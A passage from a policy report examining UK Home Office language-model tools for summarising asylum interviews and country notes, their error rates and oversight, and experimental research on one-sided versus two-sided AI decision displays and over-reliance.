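That is a gap of 32 percentage points, but the researchers chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. For the four models with figures in the earlier version, between 1.4% and 2.2% of review summaries had such changes. If 2% did, and each raised the chance of a purchase by 32 points, the average effect across all summaries would be about 0.6 points, plus the effect of any milder changes. The experiment shows that a badly framed summary can have a large effect on its reader, but it can't show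 how large the effect would be on officials, who have training and, usually, access to the original.

### The UK's asylum tools

The Home Office uses two language-model tools for asylum claims, both separate from IPIC. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) summarises interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The Asylum Policy Search tool (APS) is a chat-style assistant that finds and summarises the department's notes on claimants' home countries. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by Open Rights Group. The group is a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions. APS reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025, and ACS reached all asylum caseworkers in April 2026.

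The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers small pilots from 2024. Caseworkers using the Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) tool logged 334 cases, and a comparison group logged 95. Those with the tool spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Caseworkers using the Asylum Policy Search (APS) tool saved 37 minutes per case on country research.

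Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the 23-minute saving is real only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This is too strong, because people can read a long document faster when they already know what it is about, and the pilot's users said the summary helped them get their bearings. But they also used it as a refresher, which suggests it replaced at least some rereading. The pilot did not measure how much of the transcript anyone read.

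Technical specialists checked every summary before the pilot's caseworkers saw any, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot's other results therefore cover only summaries that passed this check. Even so, of the only 26 users who answered a survey, about six (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

The Home Office concluded that ACS neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions, because a similar share of decisions in both groups passed its internal quality check. But such a check can easily miss a shift toward granting or refusing claims, because either decision can pass when a competent official could reasonably grant or refuse the claim, much as a Canadian court can find either outcome of a visa application reasonable. The samples of 334 and 95 cases were also too small to reliably reveal a difference in grant rates below around 16 percentage points,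 if about half of claims succeed. According to the evaluation, there was no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, and the pilot was too small to test every characteristic.

None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people are bad at noticing this kind of influence. For example, Green and Chen's participants did not seem to notice that a risk score had made them more cautious.

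APS raises a slightly different problem because its answer depends on the question. Asking "Is it safe for a journalist to return?" instead of "What dangers do journalists face?" could produce a different summary of the same country note. The Home Office designed the tool so that caseworkers still have to open the full note. In the pilot, 79% of survey respondents were confident that the tool's answers represented the notes accurately, and 5% were not.

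### Errors since the roll-out

Home Office specialists checked 203 ACS summaries between April and July 2026, and 45 (22%) failed the initial assessment. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the specialists examined 56 at a second stage and that 30 of these failed, or 15% of the original sample. Open Rights Group calls both rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9%.

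The comparison is less reliable than it sounds because the standards differ. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. According to the marking rules that Illingworth quotes, a live summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. Usefulness may be a stricter test than the pilot's. However, a low score for relevance, which measures whether the summary left out the most important facts, does not alone make a live summary fail.

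That last rule matters more for framing than the failure rate does. Specialists could still fail a summary with serious gaps because it doesn't give a quick idea of the case. But a one-sided summary can be clear, consistent and very useful for that purpose, so it could pass on both counts.

Open Rights Group estimates that specialists checked about 0.3% of summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries ACS produced, so the estimate assumes one for each of roughly 70,000 cases over the four months. If there were fewer summaries, the share checked was higher. Checking 203 summaries gives a fair idea of the error rate if the specialists chose them at random. But checking so few does almost nothing to stop individual errors, whereas the pilot's specialists could remove every bad summary they found.

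Illingworth says the inbox where caseworkers can report problems received seven reports in four months. This number is a poor measure of how many summaries were bad, because a caseworker who suspects an omission has to search a long transcript, and the pilot version gave no references to the relevant passages. The designers left the references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

APS is checked even less. Electronic Immigration Network reported that Anna Turley, the minister responsible, confirmed in August 2026 that testing of APS had stopped.

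### Who decides, and who may see the summary

The Home Office's main response to its critics is that caseworkers make the decisions. In the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, Alex Norris, Turley's predecessor, said that ACS is only an aid and that caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim. Ministers say that caseworkers still read every document, and have cited a monthly check on whether they do.

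Alsherif and Deen (2026) reply in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers read the tools' text before deciding, so a human signature at the end doesn't remove its influence. They add that the department does not require caseworkers to check the output against the source. Both accounts can be true, since a caseworker can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary.

Reading the transcript must help caseworkers resist a summary's framing, but perhaps not enough, since the students tested by Brenner and colleagues had all the facts and still leaned towards the side whose arguments they had read. A summary probably influences caseworkers less if they read it after the transcript, when they have already formed a view.

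Conditions in the asylum system make heavy use of summaries more likely. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that the main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for over two years, partly because managers concentrated on output. Electronic Immigration Network puts annual turnover among decision-makers at 42.2% and says those who left had typically stayed about 11 months. Inexperienced staff with targets to meet have good reason to rely on a summary. They are also the most likely to miss something important in 50 pages of transcript, so a good summary could improve their decisions.

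The Home Office does not show claimants the summary, so they can't correct it. It also doesn't tell them that it has used AI. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the department said that it does not give claimants details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this. But unlike most office software, a summary restates what the claimant said, and claimants may correct the record of the interview.

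Three barristers examined the tools in *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which the campaign organisation Open Rights Group commissioned. They concluded that the failure to tell claimants about the tools is probably unlawful, according to the group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*. The opinion also raises possible breaches of data protection law if claimants cannot correct inaccurate summaries. It is legal advice, not a court ruling. A right to correct inaccuracies would do little about a one-sided summary in which every statement is true, although a claimant who saw it could point out what was missing.

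In October 2026, Open Rights Group called on the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. The department plans no such audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration" (quoted in Illingworth). Open Rights Group also questions the time savings, because the monthly number of initial asylum decisions since April was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. The drop is weak evidence against ACS, since staffing, policy and the mix of claims also affect the number of decisions.

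If a refused claimant appeals, the judge may also read a generated summary. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that training materials encourage immigration judges to use AI for case outlines, summaries of the evidence and lists of disputed issues, though not for analysis. If both summaries omitted the same kinds of facts, the appeal would be a weaker safeguard than it appears.

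### How to test which way summaries lean

No published test shows whether the Home Office's summaries lean towards grant or refusal. As an informal substitute, Illingworth rebuilt the unpublished prompt by guesswork, sat the interview in person and ran the imitation a hundred times. This can show how much such summaries vary between runs, but not how the Home Office's own tool behaves.

A proper test could begin with the text alone. Specialists would read transcripts from closed cases, then list and weight the facts on each side before seeing any summary. They would then record which facts the summary kept, where it put them and what headings it gave them. To check how the summary handled hesitations, they could borrow from the checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), which includes checking whether a summary drops words such as "may" or "suggests"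 and so overstates a conclusion. Rerunning the tool on the same transcripts with only the claimant's nationality changed would show whether it treats nationalities differently.

The text of the summaries can't show whether caseworkers correct for a lean in it, so the Home Office would also need to test how the summaries affect decisions. It could randomly split caseworkers into two groups and give both the same closed cases under normal time pressure. One group would see only the transcript, and the other would see the transcript and the ACS summary. Everyone would decide each claim and estimate how likely the account was to be true. If the group with summaries granted 45% of claims and the other group 50%, the summaries would lean towards refusal.

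Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the pilot. When about half of claims succeed, each group needs roughly 4/d² independent decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d. That means 400 decisions per group for a difference of ten percentage points and 1,600 for five. If several caseworkers in each group decided the same case, the researchers could also measure how often caseworkers disagree without any summary. They could then tell whether summaries were changing individual outcomes in both directions while leaving the average the same.

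Caseworkers who read only the transcript also miss things, so a difference between the groups would not by itself prove that the summaries were harmful. To provide a benchmark, a panel of experienced decision-makers could decide the same cases without summaries or a time limit. If the summaries moved decisions away from the panel's, the Home Office would have good reason to change or withdraw the tool.

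## Showing both sides: what the tests found

One-sided lists, explanations and summaries can mislead an official. An obvious remedy is to show the reasons on both sides, and researchers have tested several displays that do this. In some of the tests, people who saw both sides followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected more of the right advice, took longer on each case, or skipped part of the evidence.

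### Three kinds of two-sided display

The simplest design pairs two arguments, such as a paragraph for granting a visa and one for refusing it. The hotel-review experiment by Reingold and colleagues used a version of this design in which a second model argued against the first.

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more ambitious design called evaluative AI. The tool shows the evidence for and against each hypothesis without recommending one, and the user decides which hypotheses to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) describes Miller's example of a screen for diagnosing skin cancer. The software rules out unlikely conditions and shows the evidence for and against the few plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. The paper adds that the approach takes more effort and is a poor fit for fast, low-stakes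 decisions.

Other researchers have developed the idea further. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes a skin-cancer tool that shows evidence the doctor has confirmed in one colour and evidence only the software has found in another. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026), Yin, Miller and colleagues propose to build such tools on computational argumentation, a set of formal methods for working out which arguments to accept when some conflict with others. They want people to be able to contest the result as well as read it.

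A contrastive explanation compares the tool's answer with the answer the user probably has in mind. For example, a tool that recommends granting a visa might explain why the applicant's family ties outweigh the earlier refusal that worries most officers. This display mentions both options but still supports only one.

### Computing a weight of evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built an evaluative display from weights of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a fact x,

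weight = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)],

which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In the invented visa file, the ratio for a permanent job is 3. With logarithms to base 2, the weight is log₂ 3, or about +1.58. Any base would do, but with base 2 each unit stands for a doubling of the odds. Lacking a permanent job halves the odds, so it has a weight of −1.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes the weights easy to draw. The starting odds of 4 to 1 are worth 2 units. Adding 1.58 for the job gives 3.58, and 2 to the power of 3.58 is 12, so the odds are 12 to 1, as before. On the screen, each fact becomes a bar that points right if it supports the hypothesis and left if it counts against it. Le and colleagues also describe a scale of seven verbal grades, from "decisive-against" to "decisive-in-favor", for readers who find the numbers hard to interpret.

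The bars leave out the starting odds. The three favourable facts in the file add up to +3.58 and the three adverse ones to −3.58, so the total is zero. A visa official could easily read zero as an even chance, but the correct figure is 80%. Le and colleagues did not have this problem because their data contained equal numbers of each outcome.

With only two hypotheses, the second set of bars also adds no information because it mirrors the first. A fact that weighs +1.58 for leaving on time weighs −1.58 for overstaying. Evaluative AI can offer more when a case has three or more possible answers.

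Le and colleagues allow for people who disagree with the software about how much a fact matters. In their formula, the person multiplies each weight by a number γ before adding the weights up. A doctor who knows that dense hair has no bearing on skin cancer sets γ to 0 for that feature. An official could do the same with a fact that the law makes irrelevant, but only if the screen shows each fact separately.

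### House prices without a recommendation

Le and colleagues tested their display on 302 members of the public, who judged whether each of 12 American houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of the house, such as its age, location and quality of construction. One group also saw the model's prediction and the weights for it. A second group saw those weights but not which price bracket they supported. The third group used the evaluative display, which showed the weights for all three brackets and no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

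| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for all three brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were right, so lower is better. Someone who is 70% sure of an answer scores 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. The group with evidence for all three brackets did better than both other groups, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.016 and p = 0.003). Still, all three groups did poorly, with average scores worse than the 0.25 a person would get by putting 50% on every chosen answer.

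The evaluative display reduced agreement with the model mostly when the model was wrong. People who saw a prediction agreed with the model 82% of the time when it was right and 74% when it was wrong, a difference of 8 percentage points. For those who saw evidence for all three brackets, the figures were 76% and 53%, a difference of 23 points, so they were much better at telling good predictions from bad ones. In the group that saw evidence without knowing what it supported, the difference was about 5 points.

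The price was the rise in under-reliance from 18% to 24%, and whether it is worth paying depends on how often the tool is right. Suppose a tool with only two possible answers produced the same rates of agreement. For every 100 cases in which the tool was wrong, switching to the evaluative display would prevent about 21 errors. For every 100 in which it was right, the switch would cause about 7. The two effects cancel out when the tool is right 76% of the time. If it is right more often than that, people make fewer mistakes in total when they see the recommendation. (This assumes that people would go on agreeing at the same rates as the tool improved.)

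In a separate study, Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their answers. Those with the evaluative display referred to the model's evidence more often than the others, and noticed when two price brackets had similar support. But for one house, all the evidence favoured the medium bracket and some counted strongly against the high one. Everyone chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price. Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence". When a model is wrong about a case, its evidence weights are usually wrong in the same direction, and removing the recommendation doesn't correct them.

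### A second test, with no improvement

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. 375 people in Germany read 20 characteristics of a person, such as age, education and health, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. Each participant judged four people and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Kornowicz drew the four from a set of 20 people, and the model was right about 15 of those 20.

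| Help on the screen | People | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, behind two buttons | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

Only the last group followed Miller's proposal, because its members chose when to look at the evidence. It had the worst average score, close to the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50% every time. But the differences in accuracy between the five groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the buttons did harm. Each person made only four judgements, so individual scores were very noisy.

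The two experiments disagree less than they first appear to. The model in Kornowicz's test was right about 75% of the time, close to the 76% at which neither display should have an advantage, according to the calculation above. The test also had only two possible answers, so the evidence could not reveal a third that people had overlooked. Kornowicz adds that the house-price task was more subjective and that Le and colleagues showed the evidence by default.

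Of the 91 people who had buttons, 57 (63%) opened the evidence on both sides in every round, usually clicking both buttons within a few seconds. People who had any kind of help mentioned fewer of the person's characteristics when they explained their method. The average was 1.6 in the group with buttons, compared with 3.1 in the group without help. Kornowicz suggests that people with help had left some of the thinking to the software, which evaluative AI was supposed to prevent.

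### The same accuracy with different mistakes

People's mistakes can change while their accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people in the United Kingdom sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, while others used one of four designs of an AI that was right 70% of the time.

Benk and Miller separated the ability to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart from the amount of evidence people wanted before they answered "yes". Let H be the share of puzzles with a theme in which a person finds it, and F the share of puzzles without one in which the person wrongly reports it. Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The two measures are

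d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means that the person needs less evidence to say "yes".

An invented example shows why c matters. Suppose an immigration official suspects 69% of the people who will abscond and 31% of those who won't. If c falls by 0.34 and d′ stays the same, the official suspects 80% of the first group and 44% of the second. If the groups are equal in size, overall accuracy falls only from 69% to 68%, but the official wrongly suspects 13 more of every 100 people who won't abscond.

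Benk and Miller found that c fell by 0.34 when the AI gave a recommendation with an explanation. A recommendation alone lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation combined with tools for exploring other interpretations lowered it by 0.21, so the tools did not undo the recommendation's influence. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation had a c only 0.09 lower than people without help, which could easily be chance. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

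This gives some support for leaving the recommendation out, but less than it seems to. The group without a recommendation differed from the group with a bare one by only 0.10, and the standard error of each estimate was 0.06. The direction of the shift might also depend on the task and on what the tool tends to recommend. Participants who knew more about such puzzles were better at telling them apart but no less affected by the recommendations. These participants were still members of the public, so this result is weak evidence about experienced officials.

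### Two arguments written by a language model

The experiments described so far displayed weights or lists. A language model can instead write a paragraph for each side, and readers then have to judge the prose as well as the facts. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this with GPT-3.5, a model several generations behind those of 2026. They gave 80 people 20 factual claims each, which other people had written to be hard to check. People judged 59% of the claims correctly with no help, 74% with an explanation from the model, and 73% with ten passages from Wikipedia. They took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages.

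Si and colleagues then separated the claims that the model's single explanation got right from those it got wrong.

| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Ten passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

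People were less accurate with a wrong explanation than with no help. Showing them arguments for both answers raised accuracy on those claims from 35% to 56%, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the claims that the single explanation got right. The model was right about 78% of the claims in the full set, so paired arguments would produce an overall accuracy of around 69%, below the 74% that people reached with one explanation. On these figures, paired arguments would lead to higher accuracy than one explanation only if the model were right less than 60% of the time. Paired arguments were no better than the passages on either group of claims.

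The loss on the easier claims is a case of false balance, in which a display makes two sides look comparable although the evidence clearly favours one. One false claim was that Joe Torre, a former New York Yankees manager, ranked third in history for games won. The argument against it correctly gave his rank as fifth. The argument in favour repeated the claim and cited Wikipedia. Both were fluent and specific, so a reader who knew nothing about baseball had no way to choose between them.

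When Si and colleagues asked people how they had decided, the most common answer, at 42%, was that one argument seemed stronger. Another 27% noticed that both arguments led to the same conclusion, as when the argument meant to dispute a claim ended up accepting it. Current models produce fewer invented facts, which should help readers. They also produce more skilful arguments for weak cases, so readers would lose some of the clues they had in 2023. It is hard to guess which change matters more, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to a new tool.

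A screen can create false balance using only true facts. Suppose another visa applicant has the same three favourable factors as the one in the invented file, but only three trivial adverse factors, each multiplying the odds by 0.9. The odds of leaving on time are 4 × 12 × 0.9³, or about 35 to 1, which is 97%. A screen with three bullet points in each column would look the same as the screen for the first applicant, whose chance is 80%. Paragraphs of equal length would also hide the difference, but weights of evidence would show it because the adverse bars would be very short.

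### Contrasts that teach

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) wanted people to learn from the tool as well as get the answer right. Participants picked the best of seven exercises for fictitious people who differed in goals, fitness and preferences. The researchers trained one model on an expert's choices and another on ordinary people's choices. The second model predicted which exercise a participant was likely to pick.

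To build the contrast, the software used the expert model's weights to score both exercises on intensity, goals and preferences. It then subtracted one set of scores from the other and included only the aspects that differed in the explanation. If the AI suggested running and most people would choose pilates for someone who wants to lose weight, the text would explain that running is a cardio exercise and that cardio helps with weight loss. It could also mention ways in which the common choice was better.

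The analysis covered 628 people, who completed five cases without help, 14 with their assigned display, and five more without help. After adjusting for how well people did at the start, those who had seen contrasts got 47% of the final cases right, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had no AI. The comparison with the last group is slightly unfair, because the researchers excluded very low scorers only from the groups with AI.

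The contrasts did not protect people from bad advice. Accuracy during the 14 assisted cases was 56% with contrasts and 58% with ordinary explanations. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either display. One likely reason is that the alternative in those cases was an even worse exercise, so neither option on the screen was correct. A visa tool that contrasted "refuse" with "refer to a senior officer" could fail in the same way if the right answer was to grant the visa.

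The learning effect still matters to agencies because an official who works with a tool for years may lose the skill needed to notice its mistakes. A display that preserves this skill could be worth having even if it has no immediate benefit. But this experiment measured learning only within a single session. People who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking gained more from the contrasts, getting 52% of the final cases right against 42% for the others.

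### Whether people read the evidence

Evidence on both sides can help only if people look at it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people check eight factual claims with an AI that was wrong about half of them. Two source documents appeared beside each claim, one click away. Participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. In total, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, almost the same share as in Kornowicz's experiment. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which the evidence was behind a link to another website and only 10–28% of people clicked.

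A written explanation made participants less thorough, with 55–57% opening every document, compared with 83% of those who had no explanation. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and neither figure depended much on the type of explanation. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents themselves reduced over-reliance. Participants also tended to trust documents containing statistics, although they didn't know who had written them. A screen that gives numbers for adverse factors and only words for favourable ones might push officials towards an adverse decision for this reason alone.

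Showing people the evidence can slow their decisions. Le and colleagues found no difference in time between displays, but in Kornowicz's experiment visible evidence added 15 seconds per case, an increase of 37%. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who had only a recommendation. If visa reviews grew longer by similar proportions, the increase would cancel the 18–30% gain in efficiency that IRCC reported for Chinook. If an agency adds a two-sided display without giving officials more time, they will probably skim it.

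### Asking people to consider the opposite

Software can ask the official to think of the other side instead of displaying it. A consider-the-opposite instruction tells people to look for reasons why their answer might be wrong before they commit. Brenner and colleagues tried something similar in their last experiment, where a single question about the missing arguments reduced the bias considerably.

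Groups can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) points out that people find it hard to argue convincingly for something they don't believe, and that the role can sour relations with colleagues. It describes an experiment in which a language model took the role while groups predicted risks. The model's challenges led the groups to examine the information more carefully and improved their decisions under some conditions.

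Software can also show counter-arguments only when users seem too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes that, when a user's trust is high, a tool should give reasons why its prediction may be wrong, and cites earlier studies in which such reasons reduced over-reliance. This would spare officials from reading counter-arguments on every file, if the software could estimate their trust reliably.

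A tool that only gives an instruction can't supply a false or exaggerated argument for the other side, but it can't supply missing facts either. More thought doesn't always lead to better answers. Kornowicz describes an earlier experiment in which people had to wait for the AI's recommendation or ask for it. They followed fewer wrong recommendations, but their overall performance did not improve.

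Making professionals commit to an answer first has a drawback. Le and colleagues cite research in which radiologists who formed their own view before seeing the AI's were less likely to use its advice, even though it was more accurate than they were. In the exercise experiment, by contrast, people who chose first and then read why the AI disagreed followed its wrong suggestions 59% of the time, as often as everyone else. Buçinca and colleagues think a critique of a person's own choice was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of deciding first.

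### Doctors, and decisions without a single right answer

Professional training does not stop people from relying on one-sided advice when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed doctors made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions, with answers from a language model and the passages it cited. This advice was still one-sided because the citations supported the model's answer. The model made the doctors more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when it was wrong.

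Sporsem and colleagues spent 18 months following the development of a tool that predicts cerebral palsy from videos of infants. Technical explanations of the model did not satisfy clinicians at a Norwegian hospital, but a simple graph of the prediction did, because they could check it against their own judgement of what they had seen in the child. Only three clinicians and nine infants took part, and the study was about trust, which can rise without decisions improving.

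The closest match to discretionary decisions comes from intensive care. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors often disagree about how much fluid a patient should get, and the guidelines don't settle it. The researchers watched six hospital teams, then asked 25 doctors to think aloud about four real cases. Each doctor had AI information for three of them, such as unusual facts about the patient, predicted risks under different treatments, or what other clinicians had done.

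Doctors were more likely to consider an option when the AI display named it. For one patient, every version of the display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid from the body. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those prescribed them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. The numbers are small, but they fit the suspicion that a detention tool which never mentions release makes release less likely. They also suggest that evaluative AI can bring options to mind, a benefit the laboratory tests could hardly detect because their participants always saw the full list of possible answers.

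An adverse flag did not always make doctors more cautious. For another patient, the display highlighted a history of heart-valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids, but a recent scan had found no current disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag looked into the contradiction, decided that the heart was sound, and felt able to give more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave that patient more than a litre. These doctors had the time and the records to follow up a warning, but an official with a queue of files may not have either.

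Information about colleagues' choices was more coercive. In four cases, doctors dropped a plan after seeing that few other clinicians had chosen it. A visa screen that showed how often colleagues grant similar applications could make decisions more consistent in the same way, but it would also discourage officials from differing when they had good reason to. When the display showed no clear difference between treatments, some doctors, including one who concluded that "there's probably not one right answer," felt free to do what they usually did.

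Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether the displays led to better treatment, and improvement is even harder to measure in administrative decisions. Over-reliance means following a tool when it is wrong. Researchers can count how often people do this in tests on house prices, incomes and trivia because they know the correct answers. If the law would support either a grant or a refusal, nobody can say which officials relied too much on the tool.

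Some considerations also have no weight of evidence to display. The formula needs two groups of past cases with different known outcomes, such as visitors who left and visitors who overstayed. In *Baker*, the children mattered because deportation would affect them, whether or not they made any future event more likely. Software could calculate how well having children predicts reliance on welfare and show the result as a bar, but that was not the question the officer had to decide. A two-sided display for such cases has to describe the considerations in words, the format in which Si and colleagues found false balance.

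The laboratory tests may understate what a two-sided display could do for officials. The people who judged houses, incomes and exercises all saw the same basic facts, and the displays changed only how they interpreted them. An official who reads a screen drawn from a long file may never see the job or the family, and a display that adds them corrects an error that these experiments did not include.

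## Principles for a balanced display, and how to test one

A screen that lists facts on both sides can still mislead if the designer picks strong facts for one side and weak ones for the other. A display is balanced if it uses the same rule to choose facts for both sides and shows how much each fact matters. For a prediction, the rule might be to show every fact that at least doubles or halves the odds.

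### The same rule, whatever the numbers

All six facts in the invented visa file pass that rule, so the screen shows three on each side. The other invented applicant had the same strengths but only trivial weaknesses, so that screen shows three favourable facts and no adverse ones. This looks lopsided, but it leads to an estimate of 98%, close to the correct 97%. A designer who insisted on equal numbers would have to put the trivial facts back, which would create false balance.

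A threshold fails when many small facts point the same way. Ten independent adverse facts that each multiply the odds by 0.8 would together cut an applicant's chance of leaving on time from 80% to 30%, and the screen would show none of them. The screen therefore needs a line showing the combined effect of everything below the threshold.

Designers of patient decision aids, which help patients choose between treatments, have worked on balance for longer than designers of administrative software. Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, reviewed 40 articles and found that only 12 defined balance. They drew on these 12 to define it as the "complete and unbiased presentation of the relevant options" and of the information about them, in both content and format. They take "unbiased" to include giving equal weight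 to positive and negative information. Equal weight may suit a patient, whose own values settle the choice, but the evidence in an official's file is often much stronger on one side.

Researchers have mostly measured balance by asking users. In the ten studies that Abhyankar and colleagues compared, between 16% and 96% of respondents called a decision aid completely balanced. The six aids that set the options side by side all scored above 70%, and the other four scored below 60%. But users can't notice that a display omits a fact they have never seen, so an official might call a side-by-side display completely balanced even if it leaves out the applicant's job.

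A checklist may not distinguish balanced displays from unbalanced ones. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* examined 51 aids and found that 96% met the criterion for showing positive and negative features in a balanced way, although only 47% met all seven criteria. Either nearly all of these aids are balanced or the criterion is easy to pass. The newest standards, *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), include ten criteria that 202 participants from 26 countries agreed were necessary to reduce biased decisions. Their agreement is a good reason to take the criteria seriously, but it doesn't show that each one works.

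### Letting the legal test choose the factors

An inclusion rule needs a list of things to look for, and the best source is the law that governs the decision. Officials have a duty to take relevant considerations into account, whether they favour the person affected or count against them. In the UK Supreme Court's *Hesham Ali (Iraq) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2016), the government wanted to deport an Iraqi man who had been sentenced to four years for drug offences and was engaged to a British woman. A tribunal had allowed his appeal. The Supreme Court held that the tribunal had wrongly left out two considerations that counted against him, the government's Immigration Rules on deportation and the fact that the couple's relationship began when his immigration status was uncertain.

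The European Court of Human Rights has listed ten factors for deciding on deportation after a crime, and Lord Kerr quotes them in the UK Supreme Court judgment. They include the seriousness of the offence, the person's conduct since then, the length of stay and the interests of any children. Most of these headings are neutral, unlike a software field called "weak ties", which has room only for facts that count against the person. Under "length of stay", an official can enter twenty years, which helps the person, or twenty months, which doesn't.

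In the same case, Lord Thomas recommended that judges write a "balance sheet". After finding the facts, the judge lists the pros and cons, then explains whether the factors in the person's favour outweigh the public interest in deportation. He took the method from family and extradition cases, and said it had made decisions there clearer and helped appeal courts. This is testimony from an experienced judge, and nobody compared decisions made with and without the sheet.

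Showing each factor's weight is harder in law. In *KB (Albania)* (2022), the Upper Tribunal considered a judge's use of scores out of ten to weigh the factors in a man's appeal about private and family life. The judge would normally have given immigration control ten points, but took off three because the government had delayed its decision. He gave the man five points for the difficulty of resettling in Albania. The man's lawyer asked whether immigration control would count for nothing after a delay of ten years.

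The tribunal held that a judge who adopts such a scoring system makes an error of law. A score gives the result of an evaluation without the reasons for it, and a maximum score limits how much one factor can count. Adding up scores also does not account for cases in which several factors matter more together than they do separately.

The ruling concerns judges, but it suggests a sensible limit for software. A likelihood ratio measures evidence about a future event, and an agency can check it against past cases. But past cases can't provide a number for how much a child's welfare should count against immigration control. For such factors, the screen should show the facts that make them strong or weak, such as the child's age and schooling, and leave the official to explain their importance in words.

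### Eight principles

Software should search for favourable facts as thoroughly as for adverse ones. An adverse-only list takes a reader of the visa file from 80% to 25%. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky found in experiments that readers correct too little even when they know they have seen only one side. This principle has the strongest evidence of the eight, although most of it comes from students and other members of the public.

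The screen should also show what the software did not search for and which documents are missing. "No property found", "property not checked" and "property document missing" mean different things, but a blank field could mean any of them. According to Abhyankar and colleagues, people ignore missing information by default. Others may guess, like the official who takes missing information about work to mean "no permanent job" and arrives at 14%. Arithmetic and the fault-tree experiments support using these labels, but the experiments did not test the labels themselves.

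A display that shows the number of visitors who overstay should show the number who leave on time next to it. The evidence for this is weak. *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease* (Caton, Aird and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 sources on how to tell kidney patients about risk. One source recommended covering both positive and negative outcomes. Another identified two decision aids that used both frames, but did not report the effect on patients. Since rewording the risk made no difference in the pretrial experiment, agencies should expect a small benefit at most, but the second number takes almost no effort to add.

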